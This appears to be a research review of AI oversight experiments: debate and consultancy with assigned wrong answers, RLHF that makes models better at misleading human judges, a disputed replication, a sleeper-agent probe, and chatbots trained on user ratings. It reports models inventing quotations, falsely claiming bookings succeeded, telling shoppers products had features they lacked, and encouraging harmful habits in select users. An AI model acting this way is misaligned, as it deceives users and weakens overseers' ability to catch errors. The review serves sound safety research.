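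When errors are rare, even a 5.9% rate of rejecting correct programs makes many rejections false alarms. If 10 programs in 100 are buggy, the models would reject about 9.9 of them along with 5.3 correct ones, so roughly a third of rejections would be false alarms. Sabotage would presumably be much less common than ordinary bugs. If only one program in 100 had a planted error and the rates stayed the same, about 85% of rejections would be false alarms.

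Each false alarm takes time to check. Trębacz and colleagues weigh the value of a reviewer's comment as

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm),

where C stands for the cost saved by catching a real problem, the cost of checking the comment, or the damage from a false alarm. Suppose that catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment is then worth making if it has at least a 29% chance of being correct. If catching the bug saves 1,000 minutes, a 2% chance is enough. OpenAI chose to let its reviewer miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers tend to bypass noisy tools. That may be sensible for everyday bugs, but an overseer worried about sabotage has reason to tolerate many more false alarms.

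People have limited patience for false criticisms. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, permanently stopped rewarding bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. False or trivial criticisms can also distract from serious errors. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers given reviews by language models found more minor problems but no additional severe ones, and saved no time.

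Adding more critics does not always solve the problem. In one case from *Refute-or-Promote*, more than 80 AI agents, some assigned to argue against the finding, agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a flaw that did not exist. A single practical test disproved the claim. But reviewers that can run code don't always run the right test. Farrag let a coding agent run the programs it was reviewing, and it ran commands in 171 of 300 reviews. In 168 of those, it ran only its own corrected version, which could not show whether the original was faulty. The agent accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 18.2% of the correct ones.

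A reviewer that rarely raises false alarms may also catch very little. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a test on known defects in real software, rated 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the tool detected only 8.1% of the defects. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. Those teams would probably check less closely for the errors the tool had missed.

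## Advisers and debaters assigned the wrong answer

In consultancy, the judge can question whoever defends the answer, unlike in Heitkoetter and colleagues' study. Researchers give an expert, who may be a person or a model, a question with two possible answers and assign the expert one answer to defend. The judge reads this consultant's argument, usually asks questions over several rounds, and then picks an answer. Debate adds a second expert who defends the other answer. Researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, while in a debate one of the two experts always defends the wrong answer.

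*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. The paper describes consultancy as a worst-case version of training on human approval, in which people can't tell true answers from false ones.

In consultancy, accuracy alone does not show the false-acceptance rate, because a judge who believes every consultant and a judge who believes none are both right 50% of the time. In debate, the judge has to choose between a right answer and a wrong one, so every error is a false acceptance and the two rates are the same.

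### How often a wrong consultant wins

Michael and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories, each around 28,000 characters long. The experts could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotes that the software marked as genuine. Most of the 19 participants, who acted as both experts and judges, belonged to New York University's debate team.

Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies with people. Wrong consultants persuaded the judge 40% of the time. If half the consultants were wrong, judges must have believed about 88% of the right ones. An opponent therefore cut the acceptance of wrong answers from 40% to 16%, a much bigger change than the ten-point gap in overall accuracy suggests. (The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy several months into the project.)

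Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested people who already had strong views about COVID-19, 34 with mainstream beliefs and 34 sceptics. GPT-4o argued about whether specific claims were true, and these judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% after a consultancy. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, the share of correct judgements fell from 61% before the conversation to 37% afterwards.

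| Experts and task | Right consultant believed | Wrong consultant believed | Wrong debater believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, on stories | about 88% | 40% | 16% |
| GPT-4, on stories | 74% | 13% | 22% |
| GPT-4o, on COVID-19 claims | 84% | 63% | 30% |

GPT-4 was a poor liar in 2023, and judges were more accurate when it defended the wrong answer than when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that catching GPT-4 in a clumsy lie was enough to convince judges it was wrong, whereas an honest consultant could never remove all their doubt. The GPT-4 results come from only 76 consultancies and 87 debates, so they are weak evidence that adding an opponent made judges less accurate.

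In the COVID-19 experiment, when a consultant defended a false belief that the judge already held, the judge kept it 81% of the time. When the judge started out right and the consultant argued against them, the judge switched to the wrong answer 51% of the time (60% for people with mainstream beliefs and 39% for sceptics). Holding the scientifically accepted view of the pandemic in general therefore gave little protection against a bad argument about a specific claim. Debate helped the mainstream group more than consultancy did, by 15.2 percentage points. Among sceptics the difference was only 4.7 points, which could easily be chance.

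Consultants assigned the wrong answer often succeeded by leaving out evidence. For *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) read the transcripts of every case in which a human judge chose wrongly on similar story questions. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of the consultant. The consultant would quote passages that seemed to support its answer and avoid the ones that refuted it. If the judge asked for contrary evidence and got none, that could mean the consultant was hiding it or that there wasn't any.

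In 67% of the failed debates, by contrast, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotes, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. Michael and colleagues also found these two problems to be the most common, at 52% and 46%. These results suggest that more skilled experts should make consultancy less reliable, because they are better at hiding evidence, and debate more reliable, because they are better at finding it.

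### Selecting the most persuasive argument

Khan and colleagues tested this prediction by selecting for persuasive arguments. In their strongest version, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 arguments for its assigned answer, and a second copy of the model picked the one it rated most persuasive. This resembles the generator described at the start, which samples many wrong answers and submits one that will pass.

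In consultancy, accuracy fell as selection got stronger, because consultants assigned the wrong answer gained more from it than those assigned the right one. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained on human approval already argue well for right answers and badly for wrong ones, so selection has more room to improve the arguments for wrong answers. In debate, accuracy rose as the debaters became more persuasive. Selection improved both debaters, but it helped the one with the right answer more.

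With this selection in place, human judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, it was right in 76% of debates and 54% of consultancies, where guessing would score 50%.

When GPT-4-Turbo judged each debate several times and the researchers took the majority verdict, accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. In consultancy, the same method lowered accuracy slightly. This would be expected if a wrong consultant misleads the judge in the same way each time, since voting only removes errors that vary between attempts.

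The benefit of persuasive debaters may depend on the task. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used nine sets of questions, including mathematics, science, logic and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and either the same model or a weaker one judged. Judges were more accurate in debate than in consultancy throughout. But stronger debaters raised accuracy only modestly, and mostly on questions about a text that the judge couldn't see. Picking the best of four arguments made no clear difference.

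### Wrong answers that the consultant believes

In the experiments described so far, the experimenter chose which answer the consultant defended. In the setup Kenton and colleagues call open consultancy, the consultant defends the answer it would have given anyway, so its wrong answers are honest mistakes. Comparing these with assigned wrong answers is the closest this research comes to comparing honest mistakes with deliberate falsehoods.

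Kenton and colleagues did this without running any new conversations, because they had already assigned the consultant each answer to every question. They checked which answer the model gave when asked directly, and kept the conversations in which it had defended that answer. The model's direct answer was right on 88% of questions about a hidden text, 84% of those without one, and 71% of those with images.

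Wrong answers the model believed misled the judge more often than wrong answers it was assigned. In open consultancy, where the model chose its side, it was about as convincing when wrong as when right. For right answers, it made little difference whether the experimenter or the model had chosen the side.

The true contrast is larger than this comparison shows, because the assigned wrong answers include the ones the model believes. Suppose the model believes 16% of the assigned wrong answers, and the judge accepts 80% of those and 50% of all assigned wrong answers. The judge then accepts only about 44% of the wrong answers the model does not believe ((0.50 − 0.16 × 0.80) ÷ 0.84).

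Kenton and colleagues think this probably happens because the questions the consultant gets wrong are harder than average, so the judge is less able to spot the error. The result therefore doesn't show that sincerity makes a model more persuasive. The same problem affected the comparison in which Haiku accepted more of Sonnet's honest mistakes than of its assigned wrong answers. It is difficult to avoid because a model usually either believes an answer or doesn't, so researchers can't compare how the same model defends the same answer sincerely and insincerely.

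Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, used questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They first measured four models' opinions, kept 145 questions on which those opinions were stable, and had the models argue both sides. In both debate and consultancy, the models won more often when they defended the side they agreed with. In consultancy, this was true whether the model had picked the side or the researchers had assigned it.

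The judge's own opinions, rather than any handicap from lying, may explain this result. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side in roughly 78% to 86% of repeated trials on a question, regardless of who was arguing. If the judge and the debaters had similar opinions, the side a debater believed was also the side the judge already favoured. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments, it rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

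Most people who use a model also know that it is usually right, but experiments with equal numbers of right and wrong consultants don't reflect this. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) showed 106 freelancers GPT-4's own answers to questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, and let them research the answers online. The participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Research questions suggested by GPT-4 did not help overall.

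Recchia and colleagues argue that someone can do well in such a test by answering the questions they know and trusting the model on the rest. This works well when the model is accurate, but it doesn't protect the person from the model's mistakes on anything they don't know. In an earlier experiment, people who could talk to GPT-3.5 answered 69% of questions correctly, compared with 75% for GPT-3.5 alone.

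Having an opponent helped the judge catch honest mistakes as well as assigned wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues also studied open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it prefers and the other must oppose it. Compared with open consultancy, the judge noticed far more often when the first debater was wrong, but was also somewhat more likely to reject its answer when it was right.

### When both debaters are wrong

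In all of these debates, the judge could rely on exactly one of the two answers being right, but in ordinary use two models can both be mistaken.

Elasky and Nakasako allowed for this in an early 2026 experiment with programming tasks. Two copies of GPT-5-mini each wrote a program and defended it. The judge, the weaker GPT-5-nano, could accept both programs, one or neither. When both were wrong, the judge's verdicts were correct 62% of the time in consultancy, where the two models argued separately, and 11% of the time in debate. The judge accepted 90% of all wrong programs in debate and 39% in consultancy, compared with 30% when it saw the programs without any arguments.

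Elasky and Nakasako suggest that when a judge watches two confident rivals answer each other's objections, the judge concludes that one must be right. That inference is sound in a debate with assigned sides but fails when both sides are wrong. Each debater's criticism of the other then makes its own wrong program look better.

However, some of the "wrong" programs may have been right. The experiment used a cleaned-up version of BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 Python tasks with tests. A follow-up paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), reports that an automated review of the original collection found problems in 57% of the tasks. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and last day, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters' programs gave ten and the judge accepted them,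 but they failed the test.

When the tests are faulty, a debate that persuades the judge of the right answer lowers the judge's score. Elasky and colleagues now attribute the high false-acceptance rate to such faults rather than to debate itself. Faulty tests could well explain part of the gap, but the follow-up's main experiments used different tasks and only one proposed answer at a time, so they don't show how much of the effect would remain with two wrong programs and sound tests. The 11% figure is therefore a reason to test debates in which both sides may be wrong, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how often judges fail in them.

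### When a few fact checks make things worse

A small experiment in 2026 with Meta's Llama models found that letting the judge check a few facts could do harm. The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 invent three continents and help write 106 questions about them. Two copies of a model with 70 billion parameters (70B) read the description of a continent and debated each question three times. The judge could not see the description but could ask another copy of the model whether the text supported a statement. The reply was "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

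| Checks allowed | Wrong debater wins, 70B judge | Wrong debater wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | – |

The 70B judge made 6 errors in 318 debates without checks and 30 with two checks. The experimenter read the debates that the judges got right without checks but wrong with them, and found two main causes of these errors.

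About 60% of the 70B judge's new errors came from a misleading "no". In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty of iron "without dispute". The text stated that the government had paid but did not mention whether there was a dispute. The correct reply was "not addressed", but the model replied "no", and the judge lost confidence in the truthful debater.

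In about 80% of the weaker 8B judge's new errors, the judge checked a statement by the debater assigned the wrong answer, found it accurate, and took it as support for a conclusion that didn't follow from it. A dishonest debater could exploit this by surrounding a false conclusion with true statements that are easy to confirm.

The first problem is partly due to a fault in the fact checker, and a better checker might remove it. The starting error rate of 1.9% is suspiciously low for a judge who knew nothing about the continents. The wrong answers were probably easy to recognize from the arguments alone, which left little room for the checks to reduce errors. The result for 20 checks comes from only 39 debates, so the true error rate could be as high as 7%.

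The quotes in Khan and colleagues' experiment had the opposite effect. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed the tool that marked quotes as genuine. That tool had a much narrower task, since it only checked whether the exact words of each quote appeared in the story. The Llama judges had to choose a few claims, phrase them precisely and work out what the replies implied, and they could make a mistake at each step.

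### When an opponent helps

The argument for debate is that an opponent has a motive to expose a lie, so the judge only has to decide whether the opponent's objection is correct, rather than find the flaw. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues based a 2018 proposal on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. The sharp drop in acceptance of wrong answers in two of the three rows above supports this assumption, at least when one side is right and both have access to the evidence.

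The evidence also has to be hard to fake. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotes, a debater assigned the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer was correct. The opponent could deny it, but the judge would have only the two debaters' claims to go on.

Debate helps less when the judge can already see everything the debaters see. On such questions, Kenton and colleagues found that weaker judges did about as well alone as after a debate, or only slightly worse. A judge as capable as the debaters did worse after a debate than alone. Part of debate's advantage over consultancy therefore comes from how badly a consultant assigned the wrong answer misleads the judge.

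Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions under which a second model helps even though nothing is hidden. One model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic then agreed or disagreed with it. The proposer defended its own answer, so its wrong answers were honest mistakes. In three of the five combinations of stronger debaters and weaker judges, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than in consultancy. The other two showed no clear benefit.

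In the three combinations that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither was true of the other two. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the share in which the judge did its own checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. The judge tended to summarize the critic's view instead. A second opinion can therefore make an overseer less careful. Since each combination met both conditions or neither, these five can't show whether one condition would be enough by itself.

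Debate also helped less when the judge was stronger. When the researchers replaced one judge with a copy of the stronger debater, debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. The new judge was better at spotting errors on its own. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument changed few verdicts.

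Even a capable and motivated opponent may be unable to identify the flaw in some long arguments. The random checks devised by Zhang and colleagues limit how often any strategy can succeed, but these experiments measure only the strategies the debaters happened to try.

### What an assigned role leaves out

A model told to defend a wrong answer may not behave like one with its own reason to mislead the judge. Khan and colleagues' models often conceded when defending a wrong answer, so the researchers reworded the prompts and used the most plausible wrong answers to reduce this. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that honesty training may also have weakened their consultants assigned the wrong answer, and suggest repeating the experiment with models that lack that training. A model with its own reason to mislead would presumably concede less easily, so these experiments may underestimate how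 often judges would be misled.

An adviser or debater who is assigned the wrong answer also can't choose when to lie. Suppose a consultant arguing for the wrong answer would win 75% of the time on half the questions and 5% of the time on the other half. An experiment that assigns wrong answers at random would measure a 40% win rate. A model that could tell the two halves apart and lied only on the first would succeed with 75% of its lies and have a record of honest answers on the other questions.

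Carro and colleagues told each model about a judge whose views conflicted with its own, then let it choose which side to argue. The models often chose the side the judge seemed to favour, but they rarely switched from their own opinion when they knew nothing about the judge. A model in open consultancy also chooses its answer, so it may pick the one that will persuade the judge instead of the one it believes. Kenton and colleagues ruled this out by using the answer the model gave when asked directly.

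Assigned roles can also exaggerate the problem. No company would deploy an adviser that defends the wrong answer half the time, and Kenton and colleagues point out that assigning wrong answers this often makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. With an ordinary model that is usually right, whether the judge accepts a wrong answer depends more on the judge's habit of trusting the model, which Recchia and colleagues studied.

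The opponent in these debates also has an assigned role, and it tries to win because the prompt tells it to. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. The experiments do not show that a model with its own aims would expose another model's lie if the lie served those aims.

Finally, the experimenters prompted nearly all of these models to argue and at most selected among their arguments. Michael and colleagues say their debaters may have missed a winning strategy for the wrong side. Looking for one would require much stronger optimization, such as rewarding a model over many debates for convincing the judge.

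## Does training on human approval teach models to mislead?

Companies already reward most chatbots for convincing people, though they don't intend to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a company collects people's ratings of a model's answers and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. The company then trains the first model to get high scores from the reward model.

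Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. R\* is what the company actually wants, such as a correct answer. R^human is the judgement of a person with limited time. R^train is the automatic score used in training, because asking a person about every answer would cost too much. R^train is supposed to track R^human, which is supposed to track R\*, and either link can fail. If only the first link fails, the model learns to exploit quirks of the reward model, and people can usually see that the results are bad. It is worse if the reward model has learned people's blind spots, because errors that get past it will then get past people too.

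### Judging the same questions before and after training

Wen and colleagues tested this by comparing models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a DeepSeek model of the same size wrote Python programs for hard algorithmic problems.

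They trained the reading model with two reward models. One was task-specific and had learned from people's judgements of arguments about such passages. The other was general and had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. For programs, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the training reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with people's verdicts about as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.59, against 0.63).

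The researchers then sampled 250 questions for each task. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after training, and both earned more money for correct judgements.

| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted | All judgements that were mistaken | Rise in approval |
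|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

Correctness barely changed, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. In all three cases, people accepted wrong outputs about one and a half times as often after training. Here the same pool of people judged ordinary mistakes and optimized errors on the same questions, a comparison that OpenAI's experiment with sneaky provers lacked.

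The readers were weak overseers even before training, when they accepted 41% to 47% of the wrong answers. Deciding by coin toss would mean accepting about half. After training, the readers accepted more than that.

Each comparison used about 100 questions, so each false-acceptance rate has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. The increases are too large for that alone to explain. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the readers and for nine of the ten programmers, not just for a few gullible people. Effort did not drop either, since readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

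Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on R\*, rewarding only correct answers and programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, and false acceptance rose much less than under the approval rewards. This shows that the increase under the approval rewards was not a side effect of reinforcement learning in general. The experiment did not establish what was wrong with those rewards, and this later became the main point of dispute.

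### How the wrong outputs changed

Before training, the reading model's errors were often easy to spot. It might defend answer A for several sentences and then conclude that B was right, or support its choice with an irrelevant quotation. After training, it argued consistently for one answer and invented more convincing evidence. When asked what would happen if funds were redirected towards open-access journals, the trained model wrongly answered that publishers would gain money. It supported this with made-up quotations giving precise figures for the benefit to the British and American economies. The figures had little to do with publishers' income, but the human reader accepted the answer and cited them as a reason.

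The trained model's faulty programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow than the original model's, so people found them harder to read and relied more on running tests. But many of these programs passed all three to five tests that a person tried, whereas the original model's faulty programs typically failed the first.

One pair of programs shows how this could mislead a careful person. The original model's program passed 58.1% of the full set of tests. Its layout was clear enough for the evaluator to notice that it missed a condition, and the evaluator rejected it. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%. The evaluator could not follow its logic, but accepted it after it passed all three tests the evaluator wrote.

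The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. But it did not write correct programs more often, so the change mostly removed signs that a program was wrong.

### Why a detector for sabotage failed

Wen and colleagues call this behaviour "unintended sophistry", because nobody asked for it. In "intended sophistry", researchers produce misleading outputs on purpose, through the prompt, the training examples or a reward designed to be exploited. Many earlier studies examined the intended kind in the hope that their findings would also apply to the unintended kind.

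They tested that hope with the probe mentioned at the start, which worked well on a "sleeper agent", the model trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. To build the original probe, researchers give a model a question, such as whether it is a helpful AI, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and record the model's internal activity each time. The difference between the two recordings defines a direction, and the probe scores each new output by how far the model's activity lies along that direction. Wen and colleagues replaced the direction with a small neural network and searched for the settings that worked best.

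The probe had an AUROC of 99.3% on the sleeper agent, meaning it had a 99.3% chance of scoring a randomly chosen bad output higher than a randomly chosen good one. It did little better than guessing on programs written by the model trained with RLHF.

One possible reason is that the sleeper agent has two distinct modes, and the probe only has to tell which one is active. A model trained for approval has no such modes. It may write correct and faulty programs in the same way, without representing the faulty ones as faulty. The failure involved one kind of probe and one small model, so it doesn't show that such errors can't be detected from a model's internals.

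### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this study but ended up disputing it. When they reran the reading experiment with the general reward model, the reward again rose while accuracy slipped. But about 98% of the trained model's answers were the same letter, A in some runs and B in others. Even the published starting model, before any RLHF, answered B 88.5% of the time.

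The cause was in the training code, which cut the passages off after 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), although they averaged about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set as lacking enough information to settle the question. The model could therefore do little better than guess on most questions.

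The reward models had even less information, because they saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story. They could not tell a real quotation from an invented one, so an argument could earn a higher score by sounding better, while being right hardly helped. Chandna and colleagues add that the original paper never mentions these limits. That is slightly unfair, since a table in its appendix shows that the reward model's inputs did not include the story, but few readers would have realized why this mattered.

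They then gave both the model and the reward model the full story. Because Llama 2 could not take in such long texts, they replaced it with a newer model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They also changed the prompts, telling the model to reason before answering and the reward model to distrust quotations that did not match the story. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward.

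To find out which change mattered, they ran the new model and prompts with the old restrictions on the story.

| | Shortened story, none for the reward model | Full story for both |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original prompts | Reward rises, accuracy slips | Not run |
| Llama 3.1, new prompts | Accuracy stays near chance but does not fall | Accuracy rises from 49% to 72% |

The bottom row shows that the model learned to answer when the story was available but learned little without it. But the left column shows that accuracy no longer fell with the new model and prompts, even without the story. This ablation result contradicts the claim in Chandna and colleagues' summary that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking (a rising reward without real improvement). They did not test the new model and prompts separately, so it is unclear which of them removed the decline.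 They reasonably take its disappearance as a sign that the original result was fragile.

The original team defends the setup as a deliberate simulation of flawed supervision, in a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with their analysis. The team argues that real people can't check a long article for every answer they rate, so a reward model without the article is a fair stand-in for them. The team also points out that developers commonly shorten inputs when computing power is scarce, and that nobody prompted or trained the model to deceive.

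The first argument is partly convincing, because a person reading 250 words a minute would get through only about a fifth of such a passage in three minutes. But they would still read some of it, and they could search the text for a quotation. The people whose ratings trained the task-specific reward model could also see which quotations were genuine. And the argument justifies only what was hidden from the reward model, whereas a company that wants its model to answer questions about a document will normally let the model read it.

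### What remains of the result

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so they give no reason to doubt that people accepted the trained models' wrong answers more often, but they do give reason to doubt the cause. The reading experiments show that a model becomes more persuasive when it cannot find the right answer and its judge cannot recognize one. They are much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which companies try to avoid both conditions. Many of the "honest mistakes" made by the original model, which served as the baseline, were probably guesses about a text it had not seen. Such guesses may be easier to catch than mistakes by a model that has read the story and misunderstood it.

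The re-examination measured the repaired model's accuracy but not how convincing its remaining errors are. In the original study, false acceptance rose by 24 points while accuracy barely changed. The repaired model was still wrong on 28% of questions, and nobody has shown those answers to people. If its wrong answers had become as convincing as those in the original experiment, the rate at which people accepted them would have risen from 46.7% to 70.2%. The share of all its answers that were both wrong and accepted would still have fallen, from 24% (0.51 × 0.467) to 20% (0.28 × 0.702). Users would be slightly better off overall, but overseers would catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

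Chandna and colleagues also did not retrain a model with the task-specific reward. Its reward model was just as blind to the story, though, and they expect the same problem.

They also didn't rerun the programming experiment, whose result has held up best. Its reward came from running the code, so a correct program always received the full reward. But roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people struggle to read. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The main weakness is the small sample of ten evaluators, and the rise in their error rates had a p-value of 0.049. The reward also depended on two easy tests rather than on anyone's approval, so the result is evidence about training against a shallow check that resembles human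 checking.

### Advisers that have the facts

Training on approval may teach a model to mislead even when the model has the correct information. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot advised customers in an online shop. It could see a table of each product's features, while the customer could see at most the price and had to ask about everything else. During training, another language model played the customer and rated the chatbot at the end of each conversation, before learning whether the purchase was any good. As training went on, the ratings rose and the value of the purchases fell.

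The researchers then had 200 people shop with the help of one of two chatbots. One had trained on these immediate ratings, and the other on ratings the simulated customer gave after seeing the outcome of the purchase.

| Result with human shoppers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
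| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

On this scale, buying nothing is worth 0 and buying a product that lacks the required feature is worth −1. Shoppers advised by the first chatbot would have done better, on average, to buy nothing. Yet at the end of the conversation they were as satisfied as the others, so no one could have told from their ratings which chatbot was misleading them. The study did not include the chatbot as it was before training, so it can't show how much of the harm to human shoppers came from training.

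*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much the same team, measured how training changed what Llama 3 told customers about whether the cheapest product had the feature they wanted. When the table showed that the product lacked the feature, the model claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. When the table didn't show either way, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The model's beliefs, estimated from its answers to multiple-choice questions, changed much less than its claims did. Training had mostly left the model's knowledge intact but made its claims depend less on that knowledge. A detector that compares a model's beliefs with its claims might therefore succeed here, even though Wen and colleagues' probe failed on their programs.

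Chandna and colleagues emphasize that users differ from paid raters. A company can give its raters documents, tools and instructions, whereas users see only their side of the exchange and reward whatever pleases them. Carroll, one of the three, had earlier worked on a study of user feedback, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). In one of its simulations, a chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Simulated users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk users out of the trip.

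In another simulation, only 2% of users were willing to reward a chatbot therapist for encouraging harmful habits. The model learned to recognize these users from their background and encouraged their harmful habits, while treating everyone else properly. An audit based on average users would miss almost all of this. When Williams and colleagues used other models to filter bad conversations out of the training data, the chatbot sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation instead. All the users were simulated, and the researchers picked situations where they expected trouble, so the results show that such training can produce manipulation but not how often it does.

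In the largest human study of trained persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss political issues with almost 77,000 people and checked over 466,000 of the models' claims. Training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting methods made them up to 27% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The study did not involve hidden facts, persuasion was the stated goal, and changing someone's political opinion is different from getting a wrong answer accepted. But nobody had rewarded the models for falsehoods, which suggests that accuracy can suffer just because the reward ignores it.

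Explanations can also win undeserved acceptance without any special training, though the evidence is thin. For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed 125 people answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong. Judging from their figures, people accepted 53% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 58% when they saw an argument for the answer. With about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group, the gap could easily be due to chance. Seeing the model's own reasoning raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 76% but of wrong ones only from 53% to 55%, so Palod and colleagues go too far in calling it persuasive but uninformative. People accepted the fewest wrong answers, 47%, when they saw arguments both for and against.

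### When persuasion earns more than accuracy

A little algebra helps to reconcile these results. Let p be the share of a model's answers that are right, a_r the chance that a rater approves a right answer, and a_w the chance that the rater approves a wrong one. The model's average approval is

A = p·a_r + (1 − p)·a_w.

If the model becomes slightly more accurate, approval rises by a_r − a_w for each unit of improvement. If its wrong answers become slightly more convincing, approval rises by 1 − p. So persuasion earns more than an equal improvement in accuracy whenever

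1 − p > a_r − a_w,

that is, when the share of wrong answers is larger than the gap in approval between right and wrong ones.

Suppose a model is right half the time, and its raters approve 80% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones. Raising accuracy by ten points adds 3.5 points of approval, while making wrong answers ten points more convincing adds 5. If the model is right 90% of the time, the same gain in persuasion adds only 1 point, and accuracy is the better investment. Persuasion also feeds on itself. Once raters approve 65% of wrong answers, ten more points of accuracy add just 1.5 points of approval. (Training may find one kind of improvement much easier than the other, so the formula gives the incentive and not the outcome.)

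In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, the reward model could not see the story, so a_r − a_w was close to zero, and the model could not raise p because it had seen too little of the story. Giving both the full text changed both quantities at once. In the simulated shop, the chatbot had the facts, but customers preferred good news and couldn't check it. When a product lacked the desired feature, the honest answer received less approval than the false one. This put a_r below a_w, so the chatbot gained approval by becoming less accurate.

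How much RLHF changes a model depends on the strength of the training, and a modest bias in the ratings can become a strong habit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies this for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false beliefs. In the standard mathematical form of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a model initially endorses a user's false belief 20% of the time, and the reward model scores endorsement one point higher than correction. With β = 2, the odds of endorsement grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the rate rises to 65%. If the reward model instead scores correction one point higher, the rate falls to 3%.

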